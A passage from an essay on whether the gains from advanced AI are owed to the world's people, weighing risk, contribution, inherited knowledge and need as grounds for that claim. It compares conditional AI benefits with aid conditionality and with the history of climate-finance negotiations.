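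One reply is that a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation will probably help her. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the case for compensation. If the wrong was acting without consent, paying the girl afterwards doesn't put it right, and the developer should have asked for consent or waited.

### Payment for data and labour

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend a universal claim to benefit materially from technologies as transformative as advanced AI may become. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share. They think no single argument proves the claim, so they combine several, one of which concerns the people who helped to build AI:

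1. Developers rely on data, labour, infrastructure and public money from all over the world.
2. Everyone who contributes to a joint product deserves a fair return.
3. Many contributors, such as the miners who dig up the minerals that AI hardware requires, have received too little.
4. Therefore, those who profit from AI owe the contributors more.

A natural objection is that the miners and teachers were paid, and that anyone who was underpaid has a complaint against an employer or a government rather than an AI company. Paying people by contribution would also be poorly targeted at reducing poverty. People in rich countries wrote a disproportionate share of the text used to train models, so an office worker in Ohio who has posted online for twenty years might have a larger claim than a farmer in Chad.

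Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that farmers, young children and people on remote islands may have contributed little. They answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so paying everyone is the best practical way to make sure nobody goes without. But a rough estimate by country would be possible, and it would probably favour rich countries.

### A return on inherited knowledge

The argument from inherited knowledge avoids this problem, because it does not depend on what living people have done:

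1. Modern AI builds on knowledge that people accumulated over centuries, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole.
2. No company or country made that knowledge alone, so it is a common inheritance.
3. Those who profit from a common enterprise owe it a fair contribution in return.
4. Therefore, AI developers owe something to humanity as a whole.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people do not have to pay for benefits they never asked for. Using knowledge also doesn't use it up. A company that trains a model on mathematics textbooks leaves the mathematics for everyone else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that developers actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it, rather than receiving the benefit passively.

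That reply supports a duty to give something back, but a bridge builder also sells the results of centuries of mathematics. The argument therefore seems to support taxing profitable companies in general, and gives little reason to single out AI. It also doesn't settle how to give back. Scientists traditionally repay their debt to earlier scientists by publishing, but publishing is one of the more dangerous ways to share advanced AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers may have to restrict dangerous knowledge, and suggest that developers provide useful tools and services instead.

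### Need

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that made difficult births much safer. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies elsewhere died for lack of it. Volvo did the opposite in 1959, when it let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use these cases to show how much can depend on whether an inventor shares. An argument from need explains what was wrong with the Chamberlens' choice:

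1. Everyone has a right to basic goods such as food, health care and schooling.
2. If a person's own government cannot or will not provide them, others who can do so at a reasonable cost must help.
3. Those who control advanced AI may soon be among the people best able to help.
4. Therefore, they owe help to anyone whose basic needs are unmet.

Governments have long recognised something like this claim. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". About one person in ten still lives on less than $3 a day.

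Opponents can reply that the duty falls on every rich person and government, so AI developers owe no more than anyone else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that when others fail to act, the duty passes to whoever can act. Some people doubt that one person's duty can grow because another neglects theirs. The duty also ends once everyone has enough, however rich AI makes its owners.

Cost is a weaker objection in a very rich world. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would give every person $40,000 a year. An extremely rich state might be able to end poverty abroad with 0.1% of its income. They argue that the difference between giving 0.1% and 10% might then matter much less than the difference between giving 0.1% and nothing.

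Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people in other countries are owed anything beyond basic needs. Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), accepts a duty to relieve starvation anywhere but thinks fuller demands of economic justice apply only among people who live under the same state. Charles Beitz and Simon Caney apply the same principles worldwide. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh side with the broader view, partly because birthplace is a matter of luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. On Nagel's view, only a minimum share of AI's gains would be owed, while on Beitz's it could be most of them.

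### What can still be withheld

Justice and safety conflict because of two claims that are each hard to deny:

1. A benefit persuades a state to accept safety rules only if the state would lose it by refusing.
2. Nobody may withhold what is owed in order to extract something else.

A government can offer as an inducement only the benefits it does not owe. Suppose a leading state is willing to give a country 20 units of benefit in total, and the country will sign a safety agreement only if signing brings it at least 6 units that it would not otherwise get. If the leading state owes the country 10 units whether or not it signs, it can make the other 10 conditional on signing, which is enough. If it owes 16, it can make only 4 conditional, and the country stays out.

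The conflict therefore depends on how much is owed and how much the giver will part with. It can arise even when there is enough money, because the same payment matters less to a country that already has more. A health minister whose clinics are well supplied will concede less for another shipment of medicines.

The four grounds also differ in who holds the claim and whether a government's behaviour could reduce it.

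| Ground | Who is owed | How much | Could refusing safety rules reduce the debt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without consent | Everyone exposed | More for a greater risk | Perhaps, if the refusal endangers others |
| Data and labour | Contributors | In proportion to what they gave | No, because they have already contributed |
| Inherited knowledge | Humanity as a whole | Unclear | Probably not |
| Need | People without basic goods | Enough to meet the need | No, because the need remains |

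### Offers and threats

Suppose the United States tells a poor country that it will receive $50 million a year if it admits inspectors. This is an offer if the country has no claim to the money. But if the country is already owed that money, the United States is threatening to withhold what it owes unless the country admits inspectors.

In *Coercion* (1969), Nozick drew this distinction between offers and threats by comparing a proposal with what would have happened without it. That baseline can be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. In one example, a slave owner who beats a man every day proposes to skip the next beating if the man does something for him. The proposal is better than the man's usual day but much worse than the treatment he deserves. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines give different answers, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The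 man would rather never be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

No country automatically receives a share of AI's gains today, so the $50 million is an offer compared with the normal course of events. But if the country is owed the money, it would prefer to be paid without conditions, and the proposal is then a threat under Nozick's test.

A proposal can also be a threat when the recipient is owed nothing. Dennis and colleagues describe a powerful state that restricts trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then eases the restrictions in exchange for concessions. Perhaps the buyers had no right to the technology, but they could normally have bought it. The same applies if a supplier lets a country's hospitals rely on its AI for years, then threatens to cut them off over an unrelated policy. If the supplier had instead stated its safety terms at the start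 and cut off a hospital for breaking them, it would be enforcing an agreement.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) added that a wrongful proposal coerces someone only if it leaves them no reasonable choice. A country with a similar offer from China could refuse the American terms. The United States would still wrong that country by keeping money it owed, but it would not have forced the country to sign. A genuine offer does not coerce a country just because the country is too poor to refuse it, though the giver may be exploiting its poverty.

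This analysis explains why donors and recipients so often fail to address each other's arguments. A donor who thinks it owes nothing regards conditional sharing as an offer, but a recipient who thinks it is owed a share regards the same condition as a threat. Calling the condition coercive cannot settle the argument, because whether it is coercive depends on whether the share was already owed.

### Three hard cases

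A poor country's government might run one large data centre and refuse to admit foreign inspectors, perhaps because its army uses the building. If the country's people are owed help because they are poor, it would be wrong for leading states to respond by cutting off all help, since patients in its clinics still need medicine and had no part in the refusal. But leading states could justly refuse to supply more AI chips, because chips in an uninspected building might endanger people everywhere. Cash is harder to judge, since the government could spend it on chips from another seller. Paying for vaccines directly would avoid most of that danger, though it might free some of the government's own money for chips.

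In the second case, a corrupt government would keep the money. All four grounds give the claim to people, or to humanity, rather than to governments, so paying a ruler who steals the money does not settle the debt, just as handing a child's inheritance to a dishonest guardian would not. Demanding published accounts is justified here because it helps the money reach the people who are owed it. Demanding that the government sign an AI treaty before its people are paid would not be justified in the same way.

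Givers could also pay people directly. Dennis and colleagues note legitimate concerns about outsiders deciding how to allocate large sums inside another country, and about transparency and political interference when payments go through local governments. A small precedent is the 2007 agreement by the United States, Switzerland and Kazakhstan to return more than $80 million, frozen in a bribery case, to poor Kazakh families through an independent foundation. But Kazakhstan's government consented, and a more hostile one might block the payments or tax them away. In that case, a trust could hold the money until it could reach people safely, and it would still be owed to them.

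The third case is a state too weak to build dangerous AI, such as a small island country with no large data centre. Its signature would make almost nobody safer, so a leading state acting only for safety would pay it nothing. But its people would suffer in a global disaster like everyone else, so on the argument from risk, each of them is owed as much as a citizen of China. If the $174 billion in the earlier windfall example were divided equally among the world's people, a country of one million would receive about $21 million.

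Paying only the states that could be dangerous also tempts other states to start AI programmes in the hope of being paid to stop. Paying every state the same basic amount would not remove this temptation while potentially dangerous states still received extra, but a smaller gap between what the two groups receive would weaken it.

### When safety is also owed

Some people would reject the choice between treating shared benefits as a debt and treating them as an inducement, because recipients have duties too. They argue that every state owes outsiders protection from serious dangers that arise on its territory, and that safety rules and inspections are how a state meets that duty for AI. A state that refuses them wrongs everyone it puts at risk, and others may withhold benefits until it complies. On this view, the condition is not an improper inducement, because it enforces a duty the state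 already has, as a court does when it suspends a dangerous driver's licence. This view fits well with the definition of benefit sharing that Adan and colleagues use, which already includes safety.

The view is attractive partly because it uses the same principle as the argument from risk. If a company in California may not endanger the girl in Azerbaijan without her consent, neither may a laboratory in a poor country. People who demand compensation for the risks that rich countries impose can't easily claim that poor countries may impose risks freely.

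But the principle applies first to the countries that create most of the danger. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* treats AI safety as something available to all, and warns that the need for broad cooperation must not make leading developers and states less accountable. A government that resists inspection of its own laboratories has little standing to punish a poorer country for doing the same. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained of a similar double standard among the nuclear powers for decades.

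Withholding medicine because a government refuses the inspections it owes also punishes the wrong people. The law often lets two parties who owe each other money set one debt against the other, but here the government owes the inspections and its citizens are owed the medicine. Many of those citizens may never have been able to vote that government out. Withholding chips or official loans falls more directly on the government that broke its duty.

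If safety is owed to everyone, paying states for it is also harder to justify. People do not usually deserve a reward for not endangering their neighbours. Rich countries might still have to cover the cost of inspections in poor ones, since a duty that is cheap for Germany could take a large part of Malawi's budget. But this would not justify the larger payments that a reluctant state might demand.

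### Whether conditions work

Even a just condition is useless if recipients get paid without meeting it. Foreign aid offers the longest record of such conditions. The economist Jakob Svensson argued in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It* (2003) that donors tended to pay out the money they had set aside for a country whether or not its government carried out the promised reforms. An aid agency gains little by withholding money it has already budgeted for a country, and the recipients know this.

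Withholding benefits is especially hard when the recipients are poor. A donor who cares about hungry people will be tempted to feed them even after their government has broken its word, which economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. The threat to stop becomes less believable as the case for helping a population gets stronger. Aid that meets a basic need is therefore a poor tool for enforcing AI safety rules, even if one thinks it fair to use it that way.

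Svensson proposed putting the money for several countries into one fund and dividing it according to how well each had kept its promises. An official who excused one country would then have to take money from another. This could make conditions on AI benefits more believable, but it would set poor countries against one another, and it would be an unfair way to divide money that they are all owed.

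Thad Dunning's *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) examined when donors' threats become believable. Earlier research had found a small positive link between aid and democracy in sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997. Dunning divided the period and found the link only from 1987 onward. He argued that during the Cold War, Western donors would not risk losing an African ally to the Soviet Union by insisting on elections, but that they could insist once the Soviet Union declined. The evidence is suggestive at best, because many countries in Africa and elsewhere became more democratic around 1990 for other reasons. Still, it is a bad sign for conditional AI agreements, since the United States and China are now competing to supply the same governments.

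The European Union's eastern enlargement is the best-known success. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier, in *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), found that candidate countries adopted EU rules mainly when the promise of membership was believable and the rules were not too burdensome for their governments. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of its first round of membership talks because of how Vladimír Mečiar's government treated its opponents. Mečiar did not give way, but a coalition of his opponents took office after the 1998 election, and Slovakia joined in 2004. The condition seems to have worked by strengthening the government's opponents, and it might have had little effect in a country without competitive elections.

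No AI proposal so far offers anything as valuable as EU membership, which brings trade, money, free movement and a vote. The EU also did not owe candidates membership, so it could withhold it without injustice. But the EU lost much of its influence over new members after admitting them. Hungary's government weakened the country's courts and independent media after 2010, and the EU struggled to respond. A safety agreement that gave its whole reward on signature would have the same problem.

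### What a model of AI developers adds

The evidence from aid and enlargement concerns governments, whereas *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models rewards and penalties among AI developers. Pairs of developers race through many rounds for a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions, while a careless one skips them and moves faster. If a careless developer finishes first, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever approach earns more.

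Suppose a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Developers would all be better off being careful if the risk of disaster were above 33%, but careful behaviour spreads by imitation only if the risk is above 78%. Between those levels, developers copy the careless winners.

Han and colleagues then let careful developers penalise careless ones by slowing them down, for instance by refusing to work with them, though this also slowed the careful developers. Penalties reduced carelessness even when they slowed both equally. But if the risk of disaster was below 33%, strong penalties held back fast development that would have benefited everyone.

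Rewards, in which careful developers help other careful ones move faster, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge, did not have this drawback in the model. They work only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If a reward cut the giver's speed by 1.5 units and raised the recipient's by 3, careful developers who gave it would tend to displace careless ones at any risk above 44% (calculated here from the model's formula).

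Few rewarders survive, however, because a careful developer that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that gives it. The rewarders still help careful behaviour spread before they disappear.

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties may work better when the danger is clearly high. This gives some support to offering benefits early, before governments agree on how dangerous AI is. But the reward in the model is extra speed that one competitor gives another. Money for a health ministry would not speed up anyone in the race, and extra speed for a runner-up could make the race more dangerous.

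### Schemes that combine the two

A fund could pay an unconditional minimum and make anything above it conditional. Half of the $174 billion in the windfall example, divided equally among everyone, would come to about $10.60 each. A country of ten million people would receive about $106 million whatever its government did. If 100 states joined a safety agreement and divided the other half equally, each would get another $870 million (calculated here). Because each member would get the same amount, the incentive to join would remain strong for a small country but be far weaker for a large one.

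This scheme answers the objection that conditions withhold what is owed, and it gives something to states too weak to be dangerous. But it doesn't settle how large the minimum should be. A government that wanted leverage would argue for a low minimum and describe anything above it as generosity. People who accept Beitz's view of justice might say that $10.60 is a tiny part of what is owed. The minimum should also take a form that is safe to give without conditions. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health or farming, which would also build trust for larger bargains.

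Another option is to allow only conditions that make the shared technology itself safe to use. A supplier of chips could require the recipient not to train forbidden models on them, but could not demand support at the UN or a promise to buy only American cloud services. Such a condition isn't a bargaining tool, just as a pharmacist who asks for a prescription isn't bargaining with the patient. Technology-sharing projects under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, show why the limit matters. Dennis and colleagues report that many included restrictive intellectual property clauses, which made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs.

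This rule answers the complaint that sharing is a disguise for foreign policy, but it doesn't answer the objection from self-determination. If a chip lets foreigners see what a country is computing, the country has less control over its own technology, even if the foreigners' only purpose is safety. The rule also wouldn't persuade many states to join an agreement, since a state that wanted no chips would lose nothing by refusing.

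Recipients could also help write the terms, but at present they mostly don't. The UN's AI Advisory Body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while only the G7 members took part in all of them. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that if sharing follows the aims of the United States and China, it will probably concentrate power further. They want countries with bargaining power to make demands on behalf of the rest. Their example is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in April 2025.

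Drafting the terms jointly with recipients addresses the objection that a few governments decide both what they owe and what others must do to receive it. Recipients might also insist that the safety rules bind the leading states, which would make the rules easier to defend as a shared duty. But a government that helped write the terms might not speak for the people who are owed the money, and a corrupt ruler's consent would do little for them. India could also use its market to win good terms for itself and leave out countries with nothing to offer in return.

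## How disputes over money delayed climate agreements

Negotiations can take years when every recipient helps to write the terms. Governments have argued since 1991 about who should cut greenhouse gas emissions and who should pay, and they did not adopt a treaty under which every country sets a target until 2015. This is a strong example for critics who fear that benefit sharing would delay an urgent safety agreement, although governments also argued about other things, and it is hard to say how much of the delay was caused by disputes over money.

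### Who cuts and who pays, from 1992 to 2009

Governments adopted the first climate treaty, the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), after only about fifteen months of formal talks, and it took effect in March 1994. Its preamble attributes the largest share of past and current emissions to developed countries. Article 3 accordingly refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities" and asks developed countries to take the lead.

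Governments agreed quickly partly because they left the hardest questions open. The European Community, Japan and most other countries wanted a target of returning carbon dioxide emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The United States opposed it, so the target became voluntary, according to a history from the United Nations University. Rich countries promised "new and additional" money but named no sum, and Article 4 of the treaty made poorer countries' efforts depend on that money. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar are still not in the annex that lists developed countries, although they are now richer than several countries on it.

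In 1995 the members of the UN climate convention agreed that their next treaty would add no new duties for developing countries. On 25 July 1997, before that treaty was adopted, the United States Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that bound rich countries without also binding developing countries to a timetable in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, required industrial countries to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 and set no such limits for China or India. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

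Russia then gained a great deal of leverage. The protocol could take effect only if the industrial countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, they could not reach that share unless Russia joined. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

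The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 was supposed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that included the United States and China. The day before it was due to end, Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020 if the major economies, including China, let others check their emission cuts. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted an accord that included both the funding and the checks. Bolivia, Sudan, Venezuela and a few others refused to accept it, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. Governments formally adopted the $100 billion promise a year later.

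In the Copenhagen negotiations, the United States used money as an inducement to make progress on inspection, which China had resisted. Money did not delay the accord, nor did it secure China's emissions target, which China had announced three weeks earlier.

### What rich countries promised and what they paid

The $100 billion was due in 2020. The OECD, which did the official counting, put that year's total at $83.3 billion. Annual finance first exceeded the target in 2022, at $115.9 billion. Members had never agreed on what should count, and most of the public money came as loans. Oxfam, a charity, estimated that the 2022 total was worth no more than $35 billion to the recipients.

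Countries also disagreed over "loss and damage", meaning harm from climate change that a country can't prevent or adapt to. In 1991 small island states proposed an international insurance pool for land lost to the rising sea. Rich countries feared that paying would amount to admitting legal liability, and in 2015 they secured a statement that the Paris Agreement's article on the subject gives no basis for liability or compensation. Countries did not agree to create a fund until November 2022, 31 years after the islands' proposal. Early pledges totaled roughly $700 million. By November 2026 the fund had received 176 requests from 119 countries, worth about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

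The islands' wait for compensation was the longest delay in this history, and it was clearly about money. It did not stop governments from adopting the convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement in the meantime.

At the 2024 conference in Baku, members replaced the $100 billion goal with a new one. Developing countries wanted $1.3 trillion a year. A late draft put the rich countries' figure at $250 billion, and members finally agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, from public and private sources. They also called on "all actors" to work towards $1.3 trillion. Rich countries wanted China and the Gulf states to pay too, but members only encouraged voluntary contributions.

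| Promise | Made | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year | 2009 | 2020 | Reached in 2022 |
| Adaptation money doubled to $40 billion a year | 2021 | 2025 | $26 billion in 2023 |
| Fund for loss and damage, no set amount | 2022 | No date | Requests for $2.8 billion |
| $300 billion a year | 2024 | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Adaptation money tripled | 2025 | 2035 | No agreed baseline |

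Adaptation money pays for projects such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops. Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* records the 2021 promise of $40 billion, and the UN Environment Programme counted $26 billion for 2023. The call to triple adaptation money came from the 2025 conference in Belém, where finance was again in dispute. C2ES (2026), an American climate policy organisation, lists finance, trade and the ambition of national plans as the most contentious issues there. The outcome repeated the call for $1.3 trillion a year, as UN News (2025) reported, and left out the plan for moving away from fossil fuels that more than 80 countries had backed.

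In Belém members had promised to triple adaptation money without setting a baseline. Tripling the $40 billion promised would give $120 billion a year, while tripling the $26 billion actually paid would give $78 billion, a difference of $42 billion a year (calculated here). Members could not settle the question at the next conference, in Antalya in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports indecision there over a proposed target of $120 billion. Members did adopt a work programme on finance, which sets deadlines, including reviews in November 2027 and November 2028, but adds no money, according to Libnanews' *COP31*. Pledges to the UN's Adaptation Fund came to about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

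### Why it can pay to hold out

Suppose two countries agree that they need a treaty, but each wants the other to pay $10 billion a year towards it. Ignoring interest, winning the argument is worth $50 billion if the treaty lasts five years and $500 billion if it lasts fifty. A year of delay does the same harm in either case, so the longer treaty gives both countries more reason to wait for the other to give way.

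Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, turned this into a model. Political scientists had tended to think that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon accepted this but pointed out that states must first choose which agreement to enforce. In his model two states choose between two deals, each preferring a different one. Both lose something every year until one of them concedes. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is

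G / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − G))

where G is the yearly difference between the better deal and the worse one, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which governments discount the future. Fearon's example has a G of 1, losses of 5 each and a discount rate of 10%. The average wait is then one year, and there is a 63% chance of agreement within that time. If governments discounted the future at only 2%, the wait would average five years. If they also lost only 1 a year instead of 5 by having no deal, it would average 25 (both calculated here).

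These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and in others one side may concede immediately. Fearon also admits that limiting the states to two deals is restrictive, because negotiators can usually agree on something in between, and money is easy to divide. In models where each side knows exactly what the other would accept, the two sides typically settle at once, but real governments don't know this. A state can convince others that it needs better terms by holding out, which shows that it can bear to go without a deal.

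Shifts in power also make agreement harder. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* models how parties divide resources when their bargaining strength changes, and predicts worse results when they are more likely to meet again. China was poor in 1992 but became the largest emitter about fifteen years later. American senators had good reason to object to terms that would treat it as poor indefinitely, and China understandably defended those terms.

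Fearon's theory fits the fight over categories well, since a country's place on the 1992 list has affected what others expect of it for more than thirty years. It fits the fights over money less well. Fearon predicts that states won't bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect anyone to enforce, and nobody can force a rich country to pay its part of the $300 billion. States may still fight over each figure because it becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, as the $100 billion did in Baku. That would also explain the dispute over the adaptation baseline, even if the money never arrives in full.

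### Was money the real obstacle?

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that free riding, which many economists would blame for the delay, has far more influence as a theory than evidence to support it. The theory is that each country waits for others to cut emissions because it bears the full cost of its own cuts while the whole world enjoys the benefit. If this were right, they say, governments would match one another's policies and do little without a treaty that limits free riding. They find neither pattern. Britain, for example, passed a law in 2008 requiring an 80% cut by 2050, when no treaty bound the United States or China.

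Their alternative explanation is distributive conflict, mainly within countries, between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain. This gives little direct support to the claim that disputes between rich and poor states caused the delay. If coal companies control a country's policy, an agreement between countries about shares would not make that country act.

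Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard free-riding models don't make either prediction. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, of which one country suffers $10. That country gains by making every cut that costs less than $10 a tonne, with or without a treaty and whatever other countries do. It still free-rides by skipping the cuts that cost between $10 and $100 a tonne. If so, the evidence Aklin and Mildenberger collected cannot show whether free riding matters. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, answer that the evidence for it is still missing. Both sides can be right, because evidence that cannot test a theory doesn't support it either.

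Two cases support the domestic explanation. Australia obtained one of the most generous targets in Kyoto, permission to emit 8% more than in 1990, but still refused to ratify until its government changed in 2007. In June 2009, the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Coal and oil states opposed the bill because of what it would cost them.

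The Senate's 1997 resolution doesn't show whether the exemption for developing countries or the cost mattered more, because it objected to both. The Paris Agreement later removed the exemption and let the United States choose its own target, but President Trump withdrew from it in both his terms, still complaining that it was unfair. Because the United States had largely set its own conditions, unfairness probably wasn't the main reason for withdrawing.

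Weak enforcement also mattered. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when it was going to miss its target by a wide margin, and faced no penalty. But weak enforcement better explains why treaties require little of governments than why they take so long to agree. Fearon cites studies of trade and finance talks in which governments worried much more about the terms than about cheating. He warns that such studies are biased, because governments that expect cheating seldom start serious talks.

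The most recent climate conference, in Antalya, ended two days late on 22 November 2026, and members rejected the presidency's overall "Antalya Pact". Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the main dispute was over whether to repeat an earlier commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands objected to a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on finance. Their publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries and might have been expected to blame rich countries' refusal to pay. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that the EU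 also raised late objections to provisions on trade. None of these accounts attributes the pact's final collapse to money.

Fossil-fuel exporters benefit from delay, and no climate fund is likely to pay them enough to give it up. In Belém, Russia and Saudi Arabia reportedly treated a plan for moving away from fossil fuels as unacceptable. The countries that backed such a plan produce only 7% of the world's fossil fuels, according to Health Policy Watch.

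Poorer countries can also lose support abroad by demanding money. In three experiments in ten major emitting countries, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger found that countries asking for financial and technical help won foreign support for it only when they also made ambitious pledges that did not depend on the help. Many poorer countries' climate plans combine a small target they will meet anyway with a larger one that depends on foreign money.

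This suggests that disputes over shares did the most damage between 1995 and 2009, when the division between rich and poor countries determined which countries had to cut emissions at all. Since then, they have affected the main treaty less and have mostly delayed funding.

### Fewer negotiators, or no justice in the treaty

In *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), the political scientist David Victor argued that the UN climate talks were delayed because they involved too many countries and too many issues. He thought a small group of large emitters should start with offers that depend on what others do. The UN climate conference has nearly 200 members, and six of them, counting the EU as one, produce roughly 60% of the world's emissions. The conference makes decisions by consensus because its members have never agreed on a voting rule.

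Copenhagen shows both the strength and the weakness of Victor's proposal for a club of large emitters. Five leaders drafted in hours what the full conference had failed to produce in two years, and then countries that had not been in the room refused to adopt it. A club can move faster, but it leaves out the island states that stand to lose most. It also would not have made the US Senate more likely to approve an agreement.

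In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach accept that rich countries should do more for poor ones but deny that a climate treaty should be the means. They argue that a treaty has to leave every state better off by its own standards, or some states won't join. If it required large emitters to pay for past emissions, they would refuse, and the world would lose the treaty without the poor gaining anything. Emission rights are also a clumsy way to help the poor. A generous allowance for a developing country may enrich the owners of its power stations, while a cash transfer or a vaccination programme could reach people who need help.

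The philosopher Henry Shue had already opposed this kind of separation in *The Unavoidability of Justice* (1992). He thought it unfair to ask poor countries to give up what they need so that rich ones can keep their luxuries. A bargain that ignores existing inequality makes it worse, because the poorer side must accept worse terms. Stephen Gardiner, debating Weisbach in *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), added that a treaty that must benefit every polluter may require victims to pay polluters to stop, which looks like extortion.

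Posner and Weisbach have the stronger argument about how to help the poor, if the separate help arrives. But poorer governments have watched rich ones reach their $100 billion climate finance goal two years late and miss the UN's aid target for decades. They have little reason to sign first and trust in later generosity, and leaving justice out of a treaty doesn't make it more feasible if they refuse to sign it. Shue's objection is therefore partly a prediction about bargaining, and the climate record supports it. However, rich countries kept liability out of the Paris Agreement, and the islands still signed because they needed the agreement more than the large emitters did.

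### Paris let each state choose its own share

In 2011 governments agreed to negotiate a treaty "applicable to all" by 2015. They adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it took effect less than eleven months later, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. Each state writes its own plan and must update it every five years. It must also report on its progress, but no one can penalise it for missing its target.

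The Paris Agreement let each country set its own emissions target, which avoided most of the dispute over who should cut. It also let President Obama join without a Senate vote. In the final hours, American officials noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide cuts. That word might have required Senate approval, so the hosts changed it to "should". For a similar reason, governments put the goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance in a separate decision, which extended it to 2025.

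Fearon's theory helps to explain the speed. A state had little reason to hold out for a smaller share when it could set its own and revise its plan within five years. The drawback was that the plans together fall short of the members' goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that full implementation of the national plans would still lead to 2.3–2.5°C of warming, and even the pact rejected in Antalya included an acknowledgement that temperatures would pass 1.5°C.

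A stricter treaty than the Paris Agreement might not have done better. Paris drew promises from nearly every country, though they were modest. The Kyoto Protocol's promises were firmer, but they came from a shrinking group, and by its second period, from 2013 to 2020, the countries with binding targets produced only about 15% of the world's emissions. Forecasts for this century's warming were around 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement and have since fallen, although some of that improvement is due to cheap solar panels.

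The agreement did not end the dispute over who pays, because the amount one state gives is the amount another receives, and the two can't set it separately. Governments now argue about it at their yearly conferences, but the treaty keeps working in the meantime. In Antalya they settled 36 agenda items despite failing to agree on the pact.

### What makes disputes over shares slow a treaty

Disputes over shares do the most harm when a treaty fixes the shares for a long time. A country can tolerate losing an argument over a five-year budget, but accepting the wrong category in a permanent treaty may hurt it for decades. A review date lowers the stakes, but it also means the parties will argue over the shares again.

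In Fearon's model, states also take longer to settle when each loses little from every year without a deal. A government that delays climate action loses little during its own term, because most of the damage comes later and much of it falls on other countries. An oil exporter may even gain from the delay. A dispute over money should be shorter when the parties who decide would soon suffer from the delay themselves.

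Procedural rules can let one state hold up an entire agreement. Requiring consensus among nearly 200 members gives each a veto, and negotiating everything as a single package lets a state block one part to get what it wants in another. Thresholds for entry into force, like the Kyoto Protocol's, give the same power to whichever large state joins last.

Finally, vague promises of money prolong disputes after an agreement is signed. Rich and poor countries have argued for years about what counts towards the $100 billion and what they promised to triple, whereas the ozone treaty's fund covers an agreed list of costs. Money speeds up a treaty when the payer has already set it aside and the recipient knows what it must do to get it. The climate promises usually met neither condition, because the ministers who made them still had to ask their parliaments for the money.

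## Ozone, the deep seabed and pathogens: three other bargains over benefits

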